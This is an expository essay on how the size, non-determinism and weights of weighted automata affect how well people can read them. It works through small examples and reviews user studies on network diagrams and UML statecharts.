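# Interpretability of weighted automata: how states, non-determinism and weights affect what people can read

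## What is a weighted automaton, and what does it mean to read one?

A weighted automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of symbols and returns a number, often the probability of that string. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger introduced these machines in 1961, and Droste and Kuske list image compression and language processing among their later uses in *Weighted automata*. A weighted automaton can be drawn with circles for states and labelled arrows for the moves between them. When the machine is small, the drawing looks easy to follow, which is a large part of why some researchers build weighted automata as stand-ins for neural networks.

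Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, conceded that the non-determinism of weighted automata "can make them hard to read when the number of states increases". They made this remark in their closing discussion and did not test it. Their experiments compared automata with networks on 48 synthetic and two real datasets, but they asked nobody to read an automaton. They offered two replies to the concern. A user can choose a smaller automaton and accept a worse match to the network, and an automaton needs less computation than a network. The second reply does not address whether a person can read the automaton.

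Eyraud and Ayache (2020) raised this worry again in the conclusion of *Distillation of Weighted Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks using a Spectral Approach*, and added negative weights as a further obstacle. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) approximate a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, and still list better interpretability among the benefits.

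### Strings, states and weights

An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, such as the letters a and b, the four bases of DNA or the words of a language. A *string* is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, including the empty string, which has no symbols.

An automaton has a finite set of *states*. It begins in a start state, reads a string one symbol at a time, and moves along *transitions*, which are rules of the form "from state q, on symbol a, go to state r". A *path* is a sequence of transitions by which the automaton can read a given string. The simplest automata only accept or reject strings, and they accept a string if at least one path for it ends in a state marked as final.

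An automaton is *deterministic* if it has one start state and at most one transition for each state and symbol. Each string then has at most one path, so a reader following the drawing never has to choose between arrows. A *non-deterministic* automaton allows several transitions for the same state and symbol, so a string may have many paths. The answer depends on all the paths together, not on a random choice among them, so the same string always gets the same answer.

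A *weighted automaton* has a number on every transition, plus a start weight and an end weight for every state. The weight of a path is the product of the start weight of its first state, the weights of its transitions and the end weight of its last state. The weight of a string is the sum of the weights of all its paths. The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, so the results need not be probabilities.

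The weights are probabilities in a *probabilistic automaton*, where no weight is negative, the start weights sum to 1, and at each state the weights of the outgoing transitions and the end weight together sum to 1. An end weight is then the chance of stopping in that state, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares to the special end-of-string symbol that language models use. In a *hidden Markov model*, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and an observer sees only the symbols that the states emit. Probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models are equivalent, and a computer can convert one into the other efficiently, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020). Both are special cases of weighted automata. A finite automaton with unrestricted real weights can compute some probability distributions that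 no finite probabilistic automaton can.

Other operations can replace ordinary addition and multiplication if they obey a few of the same laws. *A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2026) studies the (min,+) version, in which weights add up along a path and a string gets the smallest total over its paths. A two-state machine of this kind can return the number of a's or the number of b's in a string, whichever is smaller.

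### A two-state example

Eyraud and Ayache give a small automaton over the alphabet {a, b}. It has two states, q0 and q1. The start weights are 1 for q0 and 0 for q1, and the end weights are 0 for q0 and 1/4 for q1, so only paths that begin in q0 and end in q1 contribute anything. There are six transitions:

| From | Symbol | To | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q0 | a | q0 | 1/2 |
| q0 | a | q1 | 1/6 |
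| q0 | b | q1 | 1/3 |
| q1 | a | q1 | 1/4 |
| q1 | b | q0 | 1/4 |
| q1 | b | q1 | 1/4 |

The automaton is non-deterministic because q0 has two transitions for a and q1 has two for b. It is also probabilistic because the weights at each state sum to 1. The weights leaving q0 are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and q1's three transitions and end weight are 1/4 each.

Take the string ab. Two paths contribute to its weight:

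- q0 to q0 on a, then q0 to q1 on b: 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24
- q0 to q1 on a, then q1 to q1 on b: 1 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/96

A third path goes to q1 and back to q0, but its product is 0 because q0 has end weight 0. The sum is 4/96 + 1/96 = 5/96, so if the machine generated strings at random, about one in nineteen would be ab.

The same calculation works with matrices. Put the transition weights for each symbol in a table whose rows are the states a transition leaves and whose columns are the states it enters:

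- Ma, the matrix for a, has the row [1/2, 1/6] for q0 and the row [0, 1/4] for q1
- Mb, the matrix for b, has the row [0, 1/3] for q0 and the row [1/4, 1/4] for q1

Start with the row of start weights, [1, 0], and multiply by one matrix per symbol:

- after a: [1, 0] × Ma = [1/2, 1/6]
- after b: [1/2, 1/6] × Mb = [1/24, 5/24]

Multiplying the last row by the end weights [0, 1/4] gives 5/24 × 1/4 = 5/96, as before. The entry 5/24 is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1/4, and those two terms are the weights of the two paths in the list above, before the end weight is applied. At each step, matrix multiplication adds the weights of the paths that meet in a state. Adding them only at the end gives the same total because multiplication distributes over addition.

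The row of numbers after each symbol is the *forward vector*, which gives the accumulated weight for each state once the machine has read that much of the string. Eyraud and Ayache call it the configuration and consider it crucial to understanding weighted automata. After the machine here reads a single a, the forward vector is [1/2, 1/6]. Both states have nonzero weight, so there is no single current state. Although the machine has only two states, different strings can produce infinitely many forward vectors.

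In a probabilistic automaton like this one, the vector also gives predictions. After the automaton reads *a*, the entries sum to 2/3, which is the chance that a string begins with *a*. After it reads *ab*, they sum to 1/4, the chance that a string begins with *ab*. So if a string begins with *a*, the chance that *b* comes next is 1/4 divided by 2/3, or 3/8.

### What counts as reading

*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gives four reasons to expect automata to be readable: they can be drawn; each step of the computation has the same form and can be checked by hand; people can generate sample strings from the machine to see what it describes; and there is a great deal of existing theory about them. The paper was written mainly with deterministic machines in mind. It also argues that interpretation depends on what the user needs from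 the model and is not a feature of the model itself. This seems right, and it means that calling an automaton "hard to read" is incomplete without saying what the reader is trying to do.

Tasks with right and wrong answers are a better guide to whether people can read a model than asking them if it seems clear. In the user tests of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how well it helped them work out what a model would do on an altered input. For an automaton, at least four tasks are worth separating: tracing one string, saying what a state stands for, describing the whole function, and predicting the effect of a change.

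These tasks differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes *local* interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision (such as why a bank's model rejected a particular loan application), from *global* interpretability, knowing which patterns hold in general. In the example, a local explanation would be that ab gets 5/96, with four fifths of that coming from the path that stays in q0 on the a. A global explanation would have to cover every string. Ayache and colleagues wanted global interpretability, which they describe as the harder problem.

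**Tracing one string** through a weighted automaton is close to what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though human limits narrow what it can mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

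Lipton also notes that simulatability could refer to either the total size of the model or the work a single prediction takes. These differ in decision trees, where the number of nodes can grow much faster than the distance from root to leaf. The difference is even greater in deterministic automata, where a string of ten symbols uses at most ten transitions, however many states the machine has. A person with a good index could therefore trace a string through a machine far too big to understand as a whole. Lipton concludes that no class of model is inherently interpretable, since a big enough decision tree or list of rules can be more opaque than a compact neural network, and there is no obvious reason to exempt automata.

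One way to read a weighted automaton is to say what each state stands for. Lipton uses the term *decomposability* for the general property that each part of a model has its own intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree means "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Some automata have this property by construction. The lecture notes *Weighted Automata* (2019) describe a language model that predicts each word from the one before it. It has one state per word, and each state means that the last word was the word assigned to that state.

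Learned automata take more work to interpret. Hammerschmidt and colleagues clustered the states of one that describes how drivers follow the car ahead. They found a loop of four, in which the driver is slower than the lead car, then level, then faster, then level again, all at a short distance. They read the loop as close car-following. This meaning belongs to a group of states and the route between them, and recognizing it took knowledge of driving. There is less to find in the two-state example. A string can end in q1 but not in q0, but after an initial "a" both states carry weight, so we can't say "the machine is in q0 when the string so far looks like this".

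**Describing the whole function.** Sometimes one sentence can describe everything an automaton computes. Droste and Kuske give an automaton with two states, p1 and p2, each with a loop for a and a loop for b, and one transition from p1 to p2 on b. Paths start in p1 and end in p2, and every weight is 1. Each path crosses from p1 to p2 on one b, so a string has one path for each b, and its weight is the number of b's in it. Changing the weights of the two loops at p2 from 1 to 2 leaves the states and arrows the same, but the automaton then computes the string's value as a binary number, with a as the digit 0 and b as the digit 1. For example, ba gets 2 and bb gets 3.

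Tracing strings correctly does not guarantee an understanding of the function. Someone could trace many strings through that second machine and never notice the binary numbers. Conversely, someone who had heard the one-sentence description could give the right answer for any string without looking at the transitions. It is not clear that every automaton has such a short description. For the probabilistic example, one can work out that the empty string has weight 0 and that the average string is seven symbols long. These global facts are far from a full description, and there may be no full description much shorter than the table of transitions.

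In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) treat **predicting the effect of a change** as a separate skill from simulation. They had 1,000 participants run a model on one input and then give its answer for a slightly different input. They tested decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks, but no automata. For the logistic regressions and the networks, participants could see their earlier arithmetic when answering for the changed input but had no blank boxes in which to redo it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the reverse task, in which a person must say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output.

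With an automaton, the change can be to the string or to the machine. Changing the first symbol of ab to b lowers the weight from 5/96 to 2/96, but most people would have to trace bb to find that out. The effect of a change to the machine can be easier or harder to work out than this. Doubling the end weight of q1 doubles the weight of every string, because every path with non-zero weight ends there. A reader can see this without tracing anything, although the results are no longer probabilities. Doubling the weight of the b loop at q1 leaves the weight of a unchanged, raises that of ab by a fifth and doubles that of bb. To predict the effect on a longer string, a reader has to know how many times each of its paths takes that loop.

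## How does the size of an automaton affect how well people understand it?

Hammerschmidt and colleagues did not discuss how many states an automaton can have before its drawing, checkable steps, sample strings and established theory stop helping the reader. Adding states affects the usefulness of these four properties quite differently.

### Which of the four properties survive growth

An automaton's size affects the readability of its drawing most. Experts can inspect an automaton by eye, as they would the design of a software controller, but only while they can see which states each arrow connects. In the best experiment on this, people failed at most path-finding tasks once a network had 50 to 100 nodes, depending on how many links it had.

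Size affects transparent computation much less, at least for deterministic machines, because the number of steps depends on the string and not on the number of states. In a non-deterministic weighted automaton, each step takes more arithmetic as the machine grows, because the forward vector has one entry per state.

Generating samples from a probabilistic machine also works at any size, since a computer can do it. But a fixed number of samples covers less of a bigger machine. If only one string in a thousand passes through a certain state, someone who reads 100 random samples has about a 90% chance of never seeing that state in use. Hammerschmidt and colleagues also mention model checkers, programs that test whether a machine has a given property, such as whether some condition will eventually come true. A model checker doesn't depend on which strings happen to be sampled, but its user has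 to know which properties to test.

The theory applies to automata of any size, and engineers who design systems with state machines already know the notation. The theory is most useful for checking a machine. For example, an algorithm can show that two automata with thousands of states behave identically, and a person can rely on that result without understanding what either one does.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues argue that how much size matters depends on the purpose, and in their own examples readers need different amounts of the diagram. One of their automata predicts short-term changes in wind speed. An expert who doubts a prediction can trace the path behind it and ignore the rest of the machine. A reader can also quickly take in the diagram's rough layout, in which the top node stands for wind that keeps its speed and the lower part holds the exceptions. In another example, researchers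 inferred an automaton from gene activity in yeast and compared the drawing with the cell cycle that biologists already knew. For that comparison, readers need to see the shape of the whole machine but not every arrow.

### Following paths in large networks

The clearest measurements of how size affects understanding come from plain networks of nodes and links. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 42 networks to each of 22 people with a background in computer science. The networks had between 25 and 175 nodes, and two, four or six times as many links as nodes. For each network, participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes along it. They could answer "unsure", and had no interactive tools, such as one for highlighting a node's neighbours.

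People did badly sooner than one might guess. The table gives the smallest size at which more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure":

| Links per node | Nodes | Links in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

With six links per node and at least 75 nodes, participants did about as well as if they had guessed at random among the six possible answers.

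These thresholds are rough, because the sizes rose in steps of 25 and each combination had only two networks. Still, the number of nodes that people could handle fell by half between the sparsest and the densest networks, so the number of nodes is a poor guide to difficulty without the number of links. The same should apply to automata. In a deterministic automaton, the alphabet limits the density to at most two transitions per state over {a, b} and at most four over the bases of DNA. A drawing may have fewer lines if transitions between the same two states share an arrow. A non-deterministic automaton can have many more transitions for the same number of states.

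Extra effort did not make up for the networks' size. In the densest networks, people took no longer to answer when there were more nodes, probably because they soon saw that the task was too hard and chose "unsure". Yoghourdjian and colleagues also measured pupil size and brain activity, which tend to rise with mental effort. Pupil dilation and most of the brain measures rose as the networks got harder and then fell for the hardest ones, even with the "unsure" answers left out. They conjecture that participants had stopped trying on those.

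An earlier experiment by Ware and colleagues used sparse networks of 42 nodes, and 93% of the answers were correct. The length and straightness of the shortest path were the best predictors of difficulty in that experiment, whereas features of the whole diagram predicted difficulty much better in the larger and denser networks. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people find the path quickly in an easy diagram, so only that path's features matter, but that they also examine many other paths in a hard one.

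This complicates Lipton's distinction between the total size of a model and the work that a single prediction takes. Even when a string uses only a few transitions, the unused arrows in a drawing can make the relevant ones harder to follow. The effect is probably weaker for tracing a string than for finding a shortest path, because each symbol determines the next move and the reader has no alternatives to compare. Finding a shortest path is more like working out the quickest way for the machine to get from a given state to a final state.

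A weighted automaton can be shown as tables instead of a tangle of arrows, since each symbol has a matrix of transition weights. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared drawings with matrices on seven tasks. Some of the networks were very dense, with up to 100 nodes and 3,600 links. According to a summary by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, matrices were better for many of the tasks on such networks. Path finding was the exception and stayed very difficult in a matrix at any density.

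For a weighted automaton, this suggests using both. A matrix should make it easy to look up whether *a* leads from state 12 to state 47, and with what weight. But to follow a route, the reader has to find the row that matches each column reached, and switch matrices whenever the symbol changes.

The survey *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian and colleagues, 2018) covered 152 studies and found that experiments on node-link diagrams rarely test directly how large a diagram people can understand. Researchers seem to make unstated assumptions about what sizes people can manage, and they compare drawing techniques within those sizes. Most of the networks in these studies were relatively small and sparse.

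### States, arrows, crossings and labels

Larger diagrams tend to have more nodes, links and crossings, so it is hard to tell which of these makes them difficult to read. Yoghourdjian and colleagues combined accuracy, response time and self-reported difficulty into one hardness score for each network, then looked for features that predicted it. The number of links, the number of nodes and a measure based on the angles at which links cross each explained about 70% of the variation in hardness. The number of crossings explained 69%.

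These features rise and fall together, so the near tie does not show that each matters by itself. The team drew each network only once, but isolating the effect of crossings would have required both a tidy and a messy drawing of the same network. There is some sign that crossings add difficulty of their own, because a model with both the number of nodes and a measure of crossings explained 84% of the variation. Path length was a poor predictor alone, but a model combining it with crossing angles also explained 84%, so longer paths do seem to be harder once clutter is taken into account.

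An example from teaching software suggests that extra arrows can make an automaton harder to read even without a matching increase in states. *Finite-State Automaton To/From Regular Expression Visualization* (Morazán and Minić, 2024) describes JFLAP, a program that can convert an automaton step by step into a regular expression, which is a formula for a set of strings. During the conversion, JFLAP draws an arrow between every pair of states that lacks one, although no string can use these arrows. On a small example, Morazán and Minić found the result hard to read even after they had moved the states around by hand. They are judging a rival to their own program, which leaves these arrows out, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the measurements on networks.

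The links in those networks were also simpler than the arrows of an automaton, which carry symbols and perhaps weights. The nearest evidence on labels comes from *statecharts*, the state diagrams of UML, a standard notation for designing software. A statechart shows the states of a system and the events that move it between them. A transition can have a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the system can take it, and a state can have *activities*, which the system performs while in that state.

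Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states*, describe an earlier experiment in which they had teachers and students at a Spanish university do comprehension tasks on 20 statecharts. States, transitions, guards and activities influenced understanding most, which suggests that understanding depends on what is written on a state diagram as well as on its shape. The diagrams varied widely on all of these measures, so the result does not show how much harder an extra guard makes a diagram than an extra state does.

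### Small state diagrams, with and without nesting

The main purpose of the 2009 paper was to test whether nesting makes a complicated system easier to understand, as software engineers widely believe. A nested statechart has *composite states*, each of which contains a smaller statechart. But in another earlier experiment by Cruz-Lemus and colleagues, 38 students answered questions about one system drawn with no nesting, one level of nesting or two, and the version with no nesting was the easiest to understand.

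They then ran five experiments with 284 people in total, using diagrams of 10 to 25 states. Each system had a nested and a flat version with the same content. Participants answered questions about moving between states with the diagram in view. In the four student experiments, each participant worked on two systems, one nested and one flat, while each professional saw only one diagram.

| Participants | System | Correct with nesting | Correct without |
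| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 fourth-year students | Cash machine | 95% | 97% |
| | Phone call | 93% | 95% |
| 178 second-year students | Cash machine | 97% | 96% |
| | Phone call | 90% | 95% |
| 14 doctoral students | Cash machine | 68% | 80% |
| | Alarm clock | 79% | 87% |
| 13 undergraduates | Cash machine | 91% | 92% |
| | Alarm clock | 95% | 87% |
| 24 professionals | Digital watch | 75% | 64% |

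In the first four rows, the second-year students answered at least nine in ten questions correctly, though most had only a few months of experience with UML. This is probably the best evidence here that ordinary readers can follow a machine with a couple of dozen states or fewer. The doctoral students and professionals in the later experiments scored lower, but their questions were harder. All of the diagrams had at most 25 states, so the harder questions probably explain much of the drop.

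Results on nesting itself are less clear. When Cruz-Lemus and colleagues pooled the experiments, they reported that nesting lowered comprehension by a third of a standard deviation, a statistically significant effect. But some of the numbers behind this result can't be right. For the cash machine in the first experiment, the paper gives standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.004. Each student answered six questions, so scores moved in steps of one sixth, and a group that averages 95% on such a test must have a standard deviation of at least 0.07. The printed figures look like variances. Treated as standard deviations, they turn a gap of two percentage points into an effect of three standard deviations, which is included in the pooled result. Nesting therefore likely harms comprehension less than reported.

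The professionals' results point the other way, but the paper's analyses of them are inconsistent. One finds a highly significant benefit from nesting, while the pooled analysis gives the same comparison a p-value of 0.088, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The group averages and their spread fit the second figure. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues suspect that nesting helps experienced readers and hinders novices. This is plausible, but results from 24 professionals on one example, a digital watch, are not enough to establish it.

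After the researchers had collected the diagrams, the professionals also filled in gaps in a written specification of the watch and tried to solve problems that the diagram did not answer directly. Those who had seen the flat diagram filled 89% of the gaps but solved only 26% of the problems. Those who had seen the nested diagram filled 78% and solved 37%. So even with a machine this small, people could remember most of what it did and still struggle to apply it. Accurate tracing or good recall of an automaton may likewise be weak evidence that a person can predict the effect of a change.

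### Counting elements instead of testing readers

It is much cheaper to count the parts of a diagram than to recruit people to read it. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, did this for two ways of controlling a robot. A *behaviour tree* has actions and condition checks as its leaves, and the robot keeps re-evaluating it from the root. A finite-state machine has one state per action, with transitions for success, failure and continuing. To compare readability, they worked out how many graphical elements each design needs for a task with M actions:

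- A behaviour tree needs about 7M − 1 nodes and links.
- A state machine that can recover from errors needs about 5M + 4 states and transitions, plus M − 1 more for every state that the robot must be able to enter from anywhere, such as "recharge".

For a simple task with four actions, the tree has 27 elements and the state machine has 24. With ten actions, the tree has 69 and the state machine has 54. In longer tasks, the state machine is still smaller than the tree if it has one "recharge" state, but not if it has two or more. A nested state machine that behaves exactly like the tree needs 141 elements for four actions by the study's formula, about five times as many as the tree.

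Iovino and colleagues acknowledge that readability is hard to quantify and often subjective. They also discuss factors that their count leaves out but that would affect a human operator. An operator watching a state machine can see from the arrows what the robot may do next. A tree would take more training to follow because it can jump to a different branch at any moment. But the operator can collapse a whole branch of a tree into one node, while the arrows of a state machine cross more and more as the task grows. These points are sensible, but the operator is hypothetical, and some of the points support state machines while others support trees.

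There is some experimental support for using the number of elements to predict how hard a diagram is to understand. In a study by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, the number of nodes or links alone explained about 70% of the variation in difficulty. But all the networks came from one generator and one layout program, and everyone did the same task, so a higher count mostly meant more of the same clutter. Using counts to compare a tree of 27 elements with a state machine of 24 requires a much stronger assumption, because an element is a different kind of thing in each.

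The number of states and transitions also doesn't account for differences between questions and readers. In the statechart experiments, scores ranged from 64% to 97% on diagrams that all had between 10 and 25 states. These counts are a reasonable way to rank automata drawn in the same style for the same purpose, but they can't show that an automaton is easier to understand than another kind of model, or that a reader can understand an automaton of a given size.

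### A diagram with 3,410 states

One large automaton proved useful to look at, although it was far larger than any in these experiments. In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) studied the Engine Status Manager, a software component in Océ printers and copiers. They used about 60 million queries to learn a state machine with 3,410 states that reproduces the component's behaviour. They also built a model directly from the software and showed that the two models were equivalent, a check that theory makes possible at this size.

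The benchmark page *Engine State Manager of Oce Printer* lists 265,980 transitions for the printer controller, or 78 per state. Yoghourdjian and colleagues tested networks of at most 175 nodes, with at most six links per node. If their participants were guessing on networks of 75 nodes, nobody could follow individual routes through a drawing of the printer controller.

Yet, according to Hammerschmidt and colleagues, people found deadlocks (situations in which a system gets stuck) in the controller by looking at the diagram. The deadlocks appeared at the bottom as groups of states that stuck out and had few connections to the rest. They were hard to see in the raw data, and inspecting the diagram helped reveal bugs the developers had not known about.

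The readers' task explains much of this. They only had to notice an odd shape, not trace a path or say what each state meant, and a sparse fringe can stand out against a dense tangle even when the tangle is unreadable. They also knew how the controller was supposed to work, so they could tell that the fringe was a fault and not a normal way of shutting down. The case shows that a large diagram can be worth drawing, but not how often this works, since nobody counted the faults that the readers missed, which would include any that left no visible mark on the layout.

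### How far this carries over to weighted automata

None of these experiments used weighted automata, so their results apply only by analogy. The general trend very likely still holds. A drawing of a weighted automaton has nodes, lines and crossings like any other network, plus a symbol and a number on every transition, so it is unlikely to be easier to follow than a plain network of the same size.

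The thresholds of 50, 75 and 100 nodes come from shortest-path searches in one family of random networks, shown on a 22-inch screen without interaction, so they do not give a maximum number of states for a readable automaton. A reader might give up on a ten-state weighted automaton because of the arithmetic, even though the drawing is still easy to follow.

The high scores on small statecharts probably overestimate how well people would understand weighted automata. Those diagrams described cash machines and phone calls, so readers could use what they already knew. A state in an automaton extracted from a neural network may be labelled only with a number. Readers of a flat statechart also follow one current state at a time, whereas a weighted automaton can have weight on every state at once.

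The experiments did not test how well people work out what each state stands for. This gets harder as an automaton grows, because there are more states to explain. Morazán, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Execution and Validation of Finite-State Machines and Pushdown Automata*, teach students to write down a condition for every state, for instance that the machine has read only repetitions of *ab* so far. Software then colours the state green or red depending on whether the condition holds. Students using an earlier version of the program regularly complained about how much clicking it took to find a step where a condition failed. The example machine in the paper has six states. The students had also designed their machines themselves, whereas someone who receives a learned automaton has to come up with the conditions from scratch.

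It would be fairly easy to test directly how size affects understanding. An experimenter can replace one state of a weighted automaton with two copies and divide the original's incoming weight between them. Every string keeps the same weight, but the machine has one more state and usually more transitions. Repeating this gives a series of machines that differ in size but compute the same function, and the experimenter could ask people the same questions about each.

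## Why is a non-deterministic automaton harder to follow than a deterministic one?

A reader can trace a string through a deterministic automaton by beginning at the start state and following one arrow for each symbol. In a non-deterministic automaton, the reader may have several arrows to choose from at each step, and one failed path does not mean that the automaton rejects the string. Non-determinism therefore makes automata harder to follow even when they have no weights and only accept or reject.

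Morazán and colleagues find that their students struggle to see why a non-deterministic machine accepts or rejects a string. Students tend to expect the transitions alone to determine the machine's next state, and some ask "How does the machine make this choice?" The usual textbook answer is that no choice is needed, because one can search a tree with a branch for every sequence of choices. The machine accepts if at least one branch reads the whole string and ends in an accepting state.

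### Tracking a set of states

Instead of drawing the whole tree, the reader can write down, after each symbol, the set of states that some path could be in. This works because two paths that have reached the same state have the same possible continuations, so they can be merged. The set is a simpler version of the forward vector, which also keeps a number for each state. A machine with n states has 2^n possible sets, including the empty one, which gives 16 for four states and more than a million for twenty.

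The rule "the third symbol from the end is a", for strings over {a, b}, has a non-deterministic machine with four states:

- State 0 is the start state. It has a loop for a and a loop for b, and a second transition for a that leads to state 1.
- State 1 leads to state 2 on either symbol.
- State 2 leads to state 3 on either symbol.
- State 3 is final and has no outgoing transitions.

A path waits in state 0, leaves on some a, and has to arrive in state 3 exactly when the string ends. For the string abaab, the reader gets these sets:

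| Symbol read | States the machine could be in |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | {0} |
| a | {0, 1} |
| b | {0, 2} |
| a | {0, 1, 3} |
| a | {0, 1, 2} |
| b | {0, 2, 3} |

The last set contains state 3, so the machine accepts. A deterministic machine would also have taken five steps, but here the reader had to move as many as three states at each step, remember that state 0 splits on a, and drop state 3 whenever another symbol followed.

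In a deterministic machine, a rejection is no harder to check than an acceptance, because each word has only one path. In the non-deterministic machine, a single accepting path is enough to show that a word is accepted. For abaab, it is the path that leaves state 0 on the middle a. To confirm a rejection, the reader has to check that every path fails. The machine rejects aabba because the third symbol from the end is b. A path can leave state 0 on any of the three a's or stay there, which gives four paths to check. Two reach state 3 too early, one gets only as far as state 1, and one never leaves state 0. An earlier version of the software by Morazán and colleagues showed a single accepting path, and they found it of little or no use for explaining rejections. Their newer tool follows all the paths, merging those that reach the same state with the same input left to read.

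### Turning the sets into states

Each set depends only on the previous set and the next symbol, so the sets can serve as the states of a deterministic machine. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott published this method, the *subset construction*, in 1959. It starts with the set containing only the start state, works out which set each symbol leads to, and repeats this for every new set until no more appear. A set is final if it contains a final state of the original machine.

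The construction gives eight states for the third-from-the-end machine. The second column shows what each state means, with b standing in for any missing symbols at the start of a short string.

| Set | Last three symbols | On a | On b | Final? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {0} | bbb | {0, 1} | {0} | no |
| {0, 1} | bba | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 2} | no |
| {0, 2} | bab | {0, 1, 3} | {0, 3} | no |
| {0, 1, 2} | baa | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 2, 3} | no |
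| {0, 3} | abb | {0, 1} | {0} | yes |
| {0, 1, 3} | aba | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 2} | yes |
| {0, 2, 3} | aab | {0, 1, 3} | {0, 3} | yes |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | aaa | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {0, 2, 3} | yes |

Only eight of the 16 possible sets occur, because state 0 belongs to all of them. A deterministic machine for this rule must have at least eight states. For example, the strings bab and bbb differ in the middle. Adding an a to each gives baba, which the machine must accept, and bbba, which it must reject, so it must be in different states after bab and bbb. The same argument applies to any two of the eight strings of three symbols.

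The argument works for any position n from the end. The non-deterministic machine needs n + 1 states and the deterministic one needs 2^n:

| n | Non-deterministic states | Deterministic states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

The numbers are large because every set is written out in advance. A reader who traces one string of 30 symbols through the 21-state machine has to follow at most 31 sets of up to 21 states each. With the deterministic machine, the same reader makes 30 look-ups in a table with a million rows.

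Determinization does not always cause this growth. *Computing the Width of Non-deterministic Automata* (Kuperberg and Majumdar, 2018) discusses the rule that some a has at least m symbols after it, which differs only slightly from the earlier rule. With m = 2, an a must occur third from the end or earlier. A deterministic machine needs just four states to check this, since it only has to detect the first a and count two more symbols. Another machine in the paper has any number of states side by side between its start state and its final state, and the subset construction reduces it to three states.

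Kuperberg and Majumdar use the term *width* for the number of states one must track at once to be sure of finding an accepting path, if one exists, without looking ahead. Their machine for the "at least m symbols" rule has width 2 for every m, so a reader who knew which two states to watch could ignore the others. In the third-from-the-end machine, a reader has to track all four states. After aaa, a path could be in any of them, and each is needed for some ending: state 3 if the string stops there, state 2 if b follows, state 1 if bb follows and state 0 if abb follows. Kuperberg and Majumdar also prove that computing the width takes exponential time in the worst case, so there is no quick general way to learn which states are safe to ignore.

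### Possible and actual transitions

A deterministic machine with n states has at most n|Σ| transitions, where |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet. Without determinism, every state can lead to every state on every symbol, so the limit is n²|Σ|. For an alphabet of five symbols:

| States | Most transitions, deterministic | Most transitions, non-deterministic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25 | 125 |
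| 25 | 125 | 3,125 |

These are upper limits, and many non-deterministic machines stay far below them. The third-from-the-end machine has seven transitions out of a possible 32. Its deterministic equivalent has 16, the most a deterministic machine with eight states and two symbols can have. For the tenth symbol from the end, the non-deterministic machine has 21 transitions and the deterministic one has 2,048. So for this rule the non-deterministic drawing has fewer states and fewer arrows, despite its higher limit.

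*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives a much larger example from network security. It combines 98 patterns for recognizing malicious file-transfer traffic into one non-deterministic machine with 30,590 states and 2,752,238 transitions, or about 90 transitions per state. Even with a one-symbol alphabet, a machine with that many states could have 936 million transitions, so this one has less than 0.3% of the maximum. That is still far too many to follow in a drawing, and the software package used in the paper could not convert the machine to a deterministic one.

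### How many paths accept a string

The number of accepting paths for a string is its *ambiguity*. Drabik, Dürr and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Complexity of Ambiguity Problems on Automata and Directed Graphs*, sort automata by how large this number can get:

- *Unambiguous*: no string has more than one accepting path. The third-from-the-end machine is unambiguous, because an accepting path has to leave state 0 on the third symbol from the end.
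- *Finitely ambiguous*: one fixed limit holds for all strings. Drabik and colleagues draw a machine that accepts a 0 followed only by 1s or only by 0s. It has two accepting paths for the string 0 and at most one for anything else.
- *Polynomially ambiguous*: the limit grows with the length of the string, but no faster than a polynomial. The two-state machine by Droste and Kuske that counts b's has one accepting path for every b.
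- *Exponentially ambiguous*: the number can multiply with each added symbol or group of symbols. If a machine has two states, both final, and each leads to both on every symbol, a string of length m has 2^m accepting paths.

Ambiguity cannot grow at a rate between these kinds of growth, such as the square root of a string's length, according to Kiefer, Mazowiecki and colleagues (2026) in *Stronger bounds on the degree of ambiguity of finite automata*. They also prove that the number of paths a string can have in a finitely ambiguous machine is at most exponential in the machine's number of states. That can still be a lot of paths, since 12 states and a single symbol are enough for 1,024.

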